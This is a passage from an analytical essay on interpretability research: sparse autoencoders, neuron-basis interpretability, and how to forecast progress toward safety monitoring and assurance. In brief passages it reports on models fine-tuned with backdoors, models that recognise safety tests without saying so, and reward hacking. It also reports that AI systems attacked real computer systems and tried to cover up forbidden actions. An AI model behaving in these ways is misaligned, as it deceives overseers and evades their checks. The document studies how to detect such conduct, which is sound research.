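The strongest evidence for a definite target comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which trained dictionaries of nine sizes on two embedding models. These models turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the typical figure was 1%. This is much more agreement than one would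 expect if the features were artifacts of the autoencoders. But embedding models don't write text, and nobody has shown that the result holds for the leading chatbots.

### Features that split and features with gaps

A small dictionary might have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found separate features for the letters and the digits in base64 instead. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. A feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "short", because "short" has its own feature.

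The usual training penalty encourages both. Suppose a model represents a labrador as "dog" plus "labrador", two directions at right angles, each at strength 1. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for using two separate features is 0.1 × 2, or 0.20. A single feature that points along their sum needs a strength of only √2, so its penalty is about 0.14. If the dictionary has room, training will add the combined feature, and the dog feature will no longer respond to labradors. If every breed gets its own feature, the dog feature becomes redundant.

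In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) proved a general version. In a dictionary that minimizes this kind of loss, no feature is active only when another one is. So the dictionary can't contain both "Labrador" and "dog" as most people would define them, even if the model represents them that way. In a wide enough dictionary, splitting continues until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 and found no exceptions on the kind of text used for training. Splitting therefore reflects the training objective and is not evidence that the model lacks general concepts.

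Peng and colleagues found that splitting can reverse. The feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as their dictionaries grew, then easier again in the largest ones. When they let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, the feature no longer became harder to find. Their autoencoders limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their total strength, so using "dog" and "labrador" together adds no penalty as long as the number stays within the limit. This probably explains why their results are more hopeful than Dorrell's theorem.

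Absorption matters for safety because an accurate label can still mislead. A feature labelled "deception" might activate on most deception but not on a kind that has its own feature, so anyone monitoring only the "deception" feature would miss that kind.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Splitting and absorption affect how an autoencoder divides up directions, but some concepts may not be directions at all. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations from Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that vary smoothly. The days of the week lay around a loop, and colours lay on a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness along it. Mathematicians call such shapes manifolds. When they moved the activations gradually from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's answers also changed gradually, which suggests that the model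 uses these shapes.

Two numbers specify a position on a circle, so a compact dictionary could describe the whole loop of weekdays with a few features that work together. Another dictionary could use seven features, one for each day. Either would reconstruct the activations, but neither set of features is the loop itself. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders do something in between, spreading each shape over many overlapping features. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to particular decades, while others became active every ten years, tracking the last digit.

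This may also be why dictionaries differ between runs, since there are many ways to cut a loop into pieces. The researchers could sometimes reassemble the pieces by looking at which features tend to be active together or to exclude one another. That method found the colours and temperatures they already knew about, and also a group of features that tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. They describe it as a workaround because many features belong to more than one shape.

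Bhalla and colleagues want researchers to treat shapes, rather than single directions, as the basic units. That would give the field a new target, but a complete list of shapes would be as hard to check as a list of directions. Bhalla and colleagues also leave open whether "manifold" is the right idea. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) expect the right description to depend on the level of detail. A model might have a feature for scientists at one level and features for Einstein and Turing at a finer one. They don't expect a single correct way of choosing the level.

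### When the answer is unique

Mathematicians call a problem identifiable if enough data would determine the answer. For autoencoders, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines this as a guarantee that two training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from the order of the features and whether each one points forwards or backwards. Agreement between runs doesn't prove the answer is right, since both could be wrong in the same way. But if two runs disagree, at least one of them hasn't found the true list of features.

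Proofs of uniqueness need a condition on the directions. If **A** is the matrix of feature directions and at most K features are ever active at once, then for some fixed γ > 0,

$$\lVert \mathbf{A}\mathbf{v} \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_2 \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{v} \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

Here **v** is the difference between two recipes, and two recipes with K features each can differ in at most 2K places. The condition means that different recipes always produce noticeably different activations. Dark red and salmon violate it because their recipes differ by 2/3 in each of the three colours, and equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out, so both recipes produce the same activation.

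Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features, and that the data include every combination of K features at sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that no other exact dictionary of features can use fewer features per input, and that any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs. If a model's activations have this structure, the dictionary is unique and researchers can sensibly look for it.

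Peng and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that such features exist, and that its conclusion is so strong that a reader could take it as a reason to doubt the assumptions. The assumption about combinations fails for real text, because no collection of text contains every combination of features. Labradors, for example, are always dogs. A further theorem does cover simple hierarchies. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, note that classical recovery proofs typically assume independent features with little overlap between their directions, which describes language poorly.

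Knowing the directions isn't always enough either. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries leave the strengths ambiguous, so two encoders can use all the same directions and rebuild the data equally well, yet mark different features as active. Two teams could then agree on the list of features but disagree about whether the deception feature was active in a given conversation.

### Why the hardness results don't settle the matter

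Even if the answer is unique, finding it could take too long. Nelson and colleagues used dictionaries of 4,096 features with 40 active at a time, which allows more than 10⁹⁶ possible sets of active features for each input, too many for any computer to try. Finding the right set is NP-hard, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites proofs that learning the directions is also computationally intractable.

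But NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, which includes inputs designed to be difficult, so it doesn't rule out a method that is fast on the inputs that come up in practice. For example, TopK recovered 99.9% of the equally common features through ordinary training, even though problems of this type are hard in general.

The conditions for a unique answer are also weaker if they only have to hold for real data. Checking the standard condition requires examining every combination of features, but Nelson and colleagues check only pairs of feature sets that occur in the data. They prove that if the condition holds for those pairs, the data are varied, and the reconstruction is good, then both the directions and the strengths are nearly unique. The remaining ambiguity shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The error of real autoencoders is far from zero, and the curve fitted to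 the GPT-4 results levels off at 0.18, so the theorem guarantees much less for them than for clean artificial data.

Computational hardness is therefore not a known barrier. Ambiguity, as with dark red and salmon, would be more serious, because researchers would need another source of information to choose between the recipes.

### Attempts to make autoencoders identifiable

Nelson and colleagues used their theory to change the standard TopK design in three ways. They let strengths be negative, so that one direction can represent both a concept and its opposite. They added a penalty that discourages overlap between features that are likely to be active together. They also replaced the single encoding pass with five, so that the encoder can revise its first estimate. The table shows the results as they added each change to the previous ones. Direction similarity is the average cosine similarity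 between matched features from different runs. Active-set overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Direction similarity, artificial data | Active-set overlap, artificial data | Direction similarity, language model | Active-set overlap, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
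| Overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five passes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data with 4,096 random directions, the full method was almost perfectly stable. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it was slightly less stable than the standard design, and simply allowing negative strengths gave the most stable results. The full method did have the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so the extra passes had some benefit.

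Nelson and colleagues blame the training process, because the new encoder is clearly able to express good solutions. If they are right, the problem is engineering. But the artificial data were built as sums of fixed directions, and Pythia's activations may not have that structure. Curved concepts or a hierarchy of features could produce the same gap between the two tests, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It would be useful to run the full method on artificial data that contain loops and hierarchies. If it failed there as well, the problem would more likely lie in the target than in the training process.

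### Tool or target

The table gives a judgment on whether each problem is a flaw in the tool or in the target. A better autoencoder or test could remove a flaw in the tool while researchers kept looking for the same list of directions. If the flaw is in the target, they would have to look for something else.

| Problem | Where the flaw seems to lie | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missed features in artificial data | Tool | The features existed, and one design found far more of them |
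| Noisy or perverse benchmarks | Tool | More data sets made one test much more reliable |
| Splitting and absorption | Tool | The training penalty produces them even if the model has general concepts |
| Different features from different runs | Both | Better designs help, but some regions may have no preferred axes |
| Curves and surfaces | Target | A loop isn't a direction, however well an autoencoder divides it |
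| No way to confirm a real model's features | Target | Nobody has defined what would make a dictionary correct |

The flaws in the target matter most for assurance. To show that no dangerous mechanism exists, a safety team has to know when its list is complete, and no current score can establish that. Dictionary learning therefore fails the measure test for assurance, and this failure is a fundamental obstacle until somebody defines the target better.

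Discovery and monitoring don't require the true list of the model's features, because researchers can test both fairly with planted flaws and labelled conversations, whether or not the features they use are the model's own.

No theorem rules out a useful dictionary for a real model, so all three uses pass the test for a known barrier, but passing it is weak evidence.

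## Whether another route avoids the obstacle

An obstacle to one method doesn't necessarily block the goal. Language models, for example, learned everyday knowledge without Cyc's hand-written rules. Several of dictionary learning's problems exist only because researchers train a second network to describe the first. A method without the second network would avoid reconstruction error, features that split, and features that change from one training run to the next.

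A new method improves the overall chance of success less if it later runs into the same obstacle as the existing one. Suppose two methods each have a 60% chance of getting past their own difficulties, and both then need a way to form a broader picture from millions of small findings, which has a 50% chance of being found. Each method alone has a 30% chance of success. If their chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 51%. Because they share the last step, it is only 42%.

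Researchers have recently taken two other routes. Some try to interpret the model's own neurons, an approach most of the field had given up on, and others have settled for partial explanations.

### A second look at the evidence for superposition

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition and that researchers can study neurons directly. Cammarata helped produce some of that evidence, and he had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and works with OpenAI, so his employer gains if people believe him.

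Much of the old evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In 2019, he and Olah also found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to feed into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other in print.

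Cammarata's retraining experiment is stronger evidence, because the rival explanations predict different results. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If superposition were the cause, the smaller networks would have been short of neurons and should have had single neurons that responded to unrelated things.

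Still, the toy networks of 2022 certainly used superposition, and real language models may too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, combinations of neurons represented many overlapping features, while some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single feature. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image network, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components. That result also fits Cammarata's account if older architectures really were messier.

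MIT Technology Review reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. That seems too harsh for the image experiments, but it was fairer for language models, where Cammarata had only preliminary audits.

### From almost none to 90%

In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for readability. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Neurons in newer designs can output negative as well as positive numbers, and the two signs of a neuron's activation, called poles, can have different jobs. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a modern open model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the other 2 to 4%.

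The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron started out detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. He counts such neurons as legible because each step follows from the one before, but a stricter judge would say that this neuron has several jobs. The figure also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations one includes. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says that the samples are small and that people should treat the score as a rough guide.

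At least three things changed between the 1.7% result and the 90% result: the models, the tools and the standard for what counts as a single job. Running the new tools on the 2023 models and grading the results with the 2023 rubric would isolate the effect of the tools.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because the 90% is an estimate of how many neurons have a describable job, whereas Hilton meant how much of the model's workings anyone has explained.

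### Circuits made of neurons

The best independent support came out before the essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features as building blocks for circuits, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a simple grammatical task, choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are" to match the subject of a sentence.

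For each version of the task, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score how much each neuron pushed the model towards the right verb. They kept the top-scoring neurons, fixed all the others at their average values, and checked on 40 new pairs whether the model still preferred the right verb. If *m* is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

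where "nothing" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the full model has a margin of 5, the circuit has a margin of 4.5 and nothing has a margin of 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse check, disabling only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons, out of roughly 460,000 in the model, came close to a perfect score on both.

Circuits of neurons had looked much larger in earlier comparisons with autoencoders because researchers had made two poor choices, unrelated to superposition, in how they tested neurons. A block of neurons produces its output by multiplying each neuron's activation by that neuron's own vector and adding up the results. Earlier researchers had mostly tested the coordinates of that sum, which mix many neurons together. Testing the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora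 and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by replacing a noisy method of scoring each neuron's importance with a better one.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the experiment in which a model works out the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that map the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. This matches what Anthropic had found with its transcoder, but the method doesn't require training one and leaves no uninterpretable errors. However, verb agreement and state capitals are easy cases, and finding a circuit for one behaviour gives little evidence of how many others a model contains.

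### Goodfire's tests on a larger model

Goodfire published its technical evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the neurons in each layer are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. They looked for three results that would have counted against neurons as an interpretable basis: that weak activations matter as much as strong ones, that each neuron has too many roles to list, or that no description predicts when a neuron fires.

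To check whether the weak activations matter, Goodfire set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons to zero each time the model ran, and its loss rose by 2.9%. If ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 11%, as in the earlier example, then by Bushnaq's yardstick this rise is like training with a little under 60% of the computing power. The figure for the GPT-4 autoencoder was 10%. The models differ and the conversion is rough, but Goodfire's model lost much less performance, even though Goodfire removed neurons throughout the model and OpenAI replaced activations at one point. However, Goodfire left the remaining neurons at their exact values, and the experiment shows which activations matter without explaining what they do.

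To list each neuron's roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, then grouped its strong activations into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

For the third check, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was 95% accurate when the comparison was random text. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.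 This last result is the most convincing, because a description that only summarized past examples would be a poor guide to new text.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, most random passages are easy to reject because they have nothing to do with Colorado. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. If a neuron fires on only one passage in 1,000, a 5% error rate also gives about 50 false predictions of firing for each correct one.

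### The choice of test texts

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that results like Goodfire's depend on which texts the researchers use. According to the post, people wanted interpretability because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation that works on familiar text may fail there. The post lists texts worth trying: prompts with a made-up pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, gibberish, odd strings known to make models misbehave, the system prompts and constitutions that developers train models to follow, and jailbreaks. It also proposes the standard that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

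This is a good objection because the small effect of removing weak activations is an average over ordinary text. A mechanism that matters once in a million tokens would hardly affect that average, even if it worked entirely through activations that Goodfire had set to zero. Explained variance was a poor guide to missing features in the experiment with invented features for the same reason. Goodfire or anyone else with the open model could close this gap in the evidence by running these tests, which would take a few weeks.

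### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's figure for weak activations came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss at 2.9%.

| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
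|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed still rose. A forecaster could see an improving trend in the share or a worsening one in the number.

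Which count matters depends on the task. Describing every neuron once is manageable. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, far fewer than the 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary, and agents can write the descriptions. Explaining an answer requires knowing what the active neurons did together, and at 286,000 active neurons per token, a 500-token answer involves 143 million activations. A single narrow behaviour can involve far fewer neurons, such as the 200 for verb agreement, but assurance also has to cover behaviours that nobody thought to study.

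The study also found that Goodfire's 92.2% leaves out the model's shared expert, which is active on every token and which Goodfire left unchanged. inneratom-ai calculates that, with the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that to 12%. The corrected result is weaker but still shows that most activations matter little on ordinary text.

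The expert neurons may look selective partly because the router sorts the tokens they receive. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study has not checked this in the model Goodfire used, and the result may not hold there. The next planned step is a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

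### Neurons as safety tools

Two posts from Anthropic's Fellows programme on 23 November are by people who don't work for Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so its contribution can be easier to interpret than its triggers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron would look like a textbook case of polysemanticity.

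Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts. These results bear on the older objections more directly than the 90% figure does, because the researchers tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

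In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons used to detect harmful text generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Much the same kind of classifier beat autoencoders at DeepMind. Neurons have the advantage that they can be picked without labelled examples, which are hard to get for states such as deception. But a language model prompted to read the text needs no labelled examples either, and prompting was among the best methods for detecting concepts in *AxBench*.

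For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods, a better result than autoencoders managed in *AxBench*.

The auditing results are the most promising. Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had fine-tuned to have backdoors and other hidden behaviours. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, and the differences helped an auditor find what the fine-tuning had added. Unlike a dictionary, this comparison doesn't need text that contains a backdoor's trigger. But it does need a copy of the model from before the flaw appeared, and no such copy exists if the flaw arose during the original training.

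### The five tests applied to neurons

The table gives a judgment for each use, based on the evidence up to early December 2026.

| Test | Discovery | Monitoring | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Yes, for planted behaviours in open models | Partly, but trained classifiers usually do better | No |
| Measure | Yes, the share of planted flaws found | Yes, error rates on labelled text | No |
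| Trend | Too early to say | Too early to say | The share of neurons needed falls, but the number rises |
| Diagnosis | Partly | Partly | No |
| No known bar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neurons do better than dictionaries on one part of the measure test. Two teams studying the same model start with the same list of neurons and know when they have reached the end of it. That removes the worry about whether a dictionary contains the model's own features, but it doesn't settle what a complete explanation would be. If 2 to 4% of the poles in a model with 1.3 million neurons remained unexplained, that would leave between 50,000 and 110,000 places where a dangerous mechanism could be. Even a perfect description of each neuron would not explain what the neurons do in combination, which Cammarata himself regards as an open question, according to *Media Monitor*.

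In the image experiments, Cammarata named a cause, removed it and got the result he predicted, which sets a high standard for diagnosis. Nobody has done the same for the gap between neurons and trained classifiers, or for the neurons that remain unreadable.

Neurons are also only part of a language model. In *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam describes the neuron blocks as fairly tractable already but expects researchers to need other methods for the residual stream and attention. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap. Superposition could therefore remain a problem there even if every neuron were clean.

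The neuron claim makes discovery look more like engineering than dictionary learning did, at least for open models. For assurance, it replaces a list that nobody could check with one that nobody yet knows how to combine into an overall account. Potts's other complaint, that the essay makes none of the underlying problems easier, goes too far for discovery but is close to right for assurance. Neel Nanda, whose team had already stopped relying on a full explanation, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability.

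### Settling for less than a full explanation

In December 2025 Nanda announced that his Google DeepMind team was turning to pragmatic interpretability, which relies on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for important safety problems. One case that influenced him was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use, which makes the test misleading. To check for this, a team needs to read one internal state reliably, but it doesn't need to explain the rest of the model.

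The main argument for this approach is that researchers find out quickly when they are wrong. With proxy tasks, they can routinely compare their methods with simpler ones. A comparison of this kind led DeepMind to give autoencoders a lower priority.

The approach has also produced tools that people use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction and doesn't require the descriptions to be true, but the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so, and the researchers confirmed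 these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark of models with planted misalignment, AI agents equipped with the tool beat the baselines and could succeed without the training data. The 2025 auditing game had left open whether examining a model's internals helps people who can't search its training data, and this result suggests that it does.

Another example is the use of probes to detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by cheating rather than by doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it using little enough compute to run in real time. These probes are useful for monitoring, though Marks would ask how much anyone had to understand to build them.

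Anthropic has now moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

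A proxy task, however, covers only problems that somebody has already thought of. Evaluation awareness, for example, became a target after researchers noticed it. A monitor that reads ten named states well gives no warning of an eleventh, so pragmatic work can improve discovery and monitoring for years without bringing assurance closer. Tools chosen for today's models may also stop working on models with a different design, and a team that looks only 6 to 18 months ahead has little reason to test this. These limits are partly why Gao still wants full understanding.

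Judging research by proxy tasks also puts basic research at a disadvantage. Cammarata spent many months re-examining an old image network and a circuit from 2019. That work would have scored zero on any proxy task, but it may have changed what researchers think is possible. Perhaps for this reason, Lindsey's team still prioritizes some basic research.

The change of direction at two leading labs isn't proof that full understanding is out of reach. Lindsey's stated reasons are mostly about urgency. But even an engineering obstacle remains until someone works to remove it, and the people best placed to do that are now spending more of their time on other work. That lowers the chance of assurance by any given date, whichever kind of obstacle remains. It also makes it harder to answer questions about both monitoring and assurance from the same evidence, because success at one no longer implies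 much effort on the other.

### If a fundamental obstacle was partly a mistake

If Cammarata is at least half right, and much of what researchers blamed on superposition came from poor architectures, weak tools and badly chosen comparisons, then a large part of the field would have spent several years mistaking a problem that better tools could largely remove for a basic fact about networks. The mathematicians who wanted to change Newton's law because they could not derive the moon's motion made a similar error.

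Forecasters should examine claims that an obstacle is "fundamental" as closely as claims that it is just "engineering". The case for superposition rested on a toy model, and the researchers who built it were unsure how far it applied. The idea was introduced with a circuit in a real image network, and by Cammarata's account that circuit was the only example anyone found there. An obstacle deserves more weight if researchers have demonstrated it many times in the kind of model that matters, and it survives better tools, than if they have inferred it from a few striking examples.

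The mistake would also count against the optimists of 2023, because Anthropic's claim that the next obstacle was engineering depended on the same diagnosis. The forecast about scaling came true, but some of the scaling may have addressed a problem that was smaller than it looked. Correct forecasts about the next step are therefore limited evidence that the forecasters understand the whole route.

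Removing superposition would still leave other obstacles on Olah's list. Missing features would matter much less, because a list of neurons has no gaps, but attention would need its own explanation, and zooming out would remain about as hard as before. A forecaster who had given each of the five hurdles an 80% chance of being overcome could increase one or two of those probabilities, raising the combined estimate from 33% to about 40 or 50%.

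Even that gain might not last. According to Cammarata, networks became easier to read by accident, because engineers changed the architecture to help deep layers learn. If a future architecture learns better but has messier neurons, developers will probably adopt it, so any forecast about reading neurons in 2030 depends partly on what architecture models will use then.

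## How to turn the judgement into a forecast

A forecaster needs more than scores on the five tests to get a probability. One method is to start from the record of past forecasts, score the use for readiness and difficulty, update on the evidence, put the results into one formula, and then allow for the research that AI systems now do. The worked example uses the monitoring question of whether an outside tester will confirm a working monitor for harmful intent by the end of 2028. Its numbers are illustrative, so other forecasters should use their own.

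### What past forecasts suggest as a starting point

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg recommends first looking at how a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, turned out, and only then at what makes the new case special. The ideal class here would be every past claim that only engineering remained, but nobody seems to have collected such claims. The closest substitute is research on how often technology forecasts come true.

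*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast counted as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for the year 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) were right. A random guess would have been right about 21% of the time.

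Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported an average score twice as high, at 76%. Ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, with partial credit allowed. Much of the difference probably comes from the rule for success. A technology passed if it had reached readiness level 8, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world by 2020, so a forecast could not fail because the technology arrived early.

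Forecast accuracy also varies by subject. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 87%, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 65%. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar gap in forecasts from 1967, with about 80% right in computing and communication and 50% or less in every other field. Albright suggested that this was because computing already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. Interpretability therefore doesn't qualify for the higher rate just because it involves computers. It has such a trend in the number of readable features, but not in the completeness of explanations.

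Interpretability questions usually ask whether something will happen *by* a date, so Kott and Perconti's rule fits them better than Mullins's. But their 76% is probably too high. They excluded forecasts too vague to score, and one of their five sources is a military adventure novel whose accuracy they call uncanny. People are more likely to go back to an old novel if its predictions came true. They also didn't count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that no one had forecast.

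The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes predictions for the following year and later grades them. Of 69 forecasts, it counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A reasonable starting probability for a published forecast that some AI development will happen by a given date is therefore very roughly one half.

None of these studies recorded whether the obstacles were engineering or fundamental, but Mullins's data offer a rough guide. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 236 (56%) had come true, whether early, late or on time. Events that still hadn't happened decades later may have needed more than refinement, though some were probably just things nobody wanted. This is a loose proxy, but it supports starting near 50% for the chance that an obstacle is engineering, rather than near 10% or 90%.

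Mullins found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, and so did Fye and colleagues (2013) in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. This is limited reassurance, because Mullins's calculation covers only the 236 events that happened, since the others have no date to compare. The NASA figures on delays have the same gap.

Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Mullins found that forecasts based on numerical trends were right 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion only 16%, although 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared old predictions of human-level AI and found that experts' dates looked much like non-experts'. So it makes sense to ask researchers what kind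 of obstacle they face, but to take the date from trends and past delays.

These studies overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies would. The same company carried out Mullins's study and the one by Fye and colleagues. Mullins and Albright both graded forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967.

### Why the seven projects give no base rate

Of the seven past projects in the case table, five eventually came close to what their leaders had promised. That fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often engineering claims come true, because we chose famous projects with clear outcomes. Someone who wanted to illustrate failure could easily choose seven others of which only one succeeded. People write few histories of projects that funders quietly cancelled after three years, so any list drawn from memory will include too few of them.

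Hindsight also affects the scores. Someone who knows that the National Ignition Facility missed its date will look harder for weaknesses in its simulations than someone reading the same documents in 2009, and someone who knows that LIGO worked will be more impressed by its noise budget. The five tests have the same problem because they come partly from cases with known outcomes.

A forecaster can reduce the effect of hindsight by removing the names and dates from old project documents and asking someone who doesn't recognize the project to score them. To get a base rate, they would need to choose a field and a year, collect every claim made that year that only engineering remained, and find out how each one turned out. Until someone does this, the old projects can serve as examples of warning signs, but they can't be used to estimate how often projects fail.

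### Readiness and difficulty for each use

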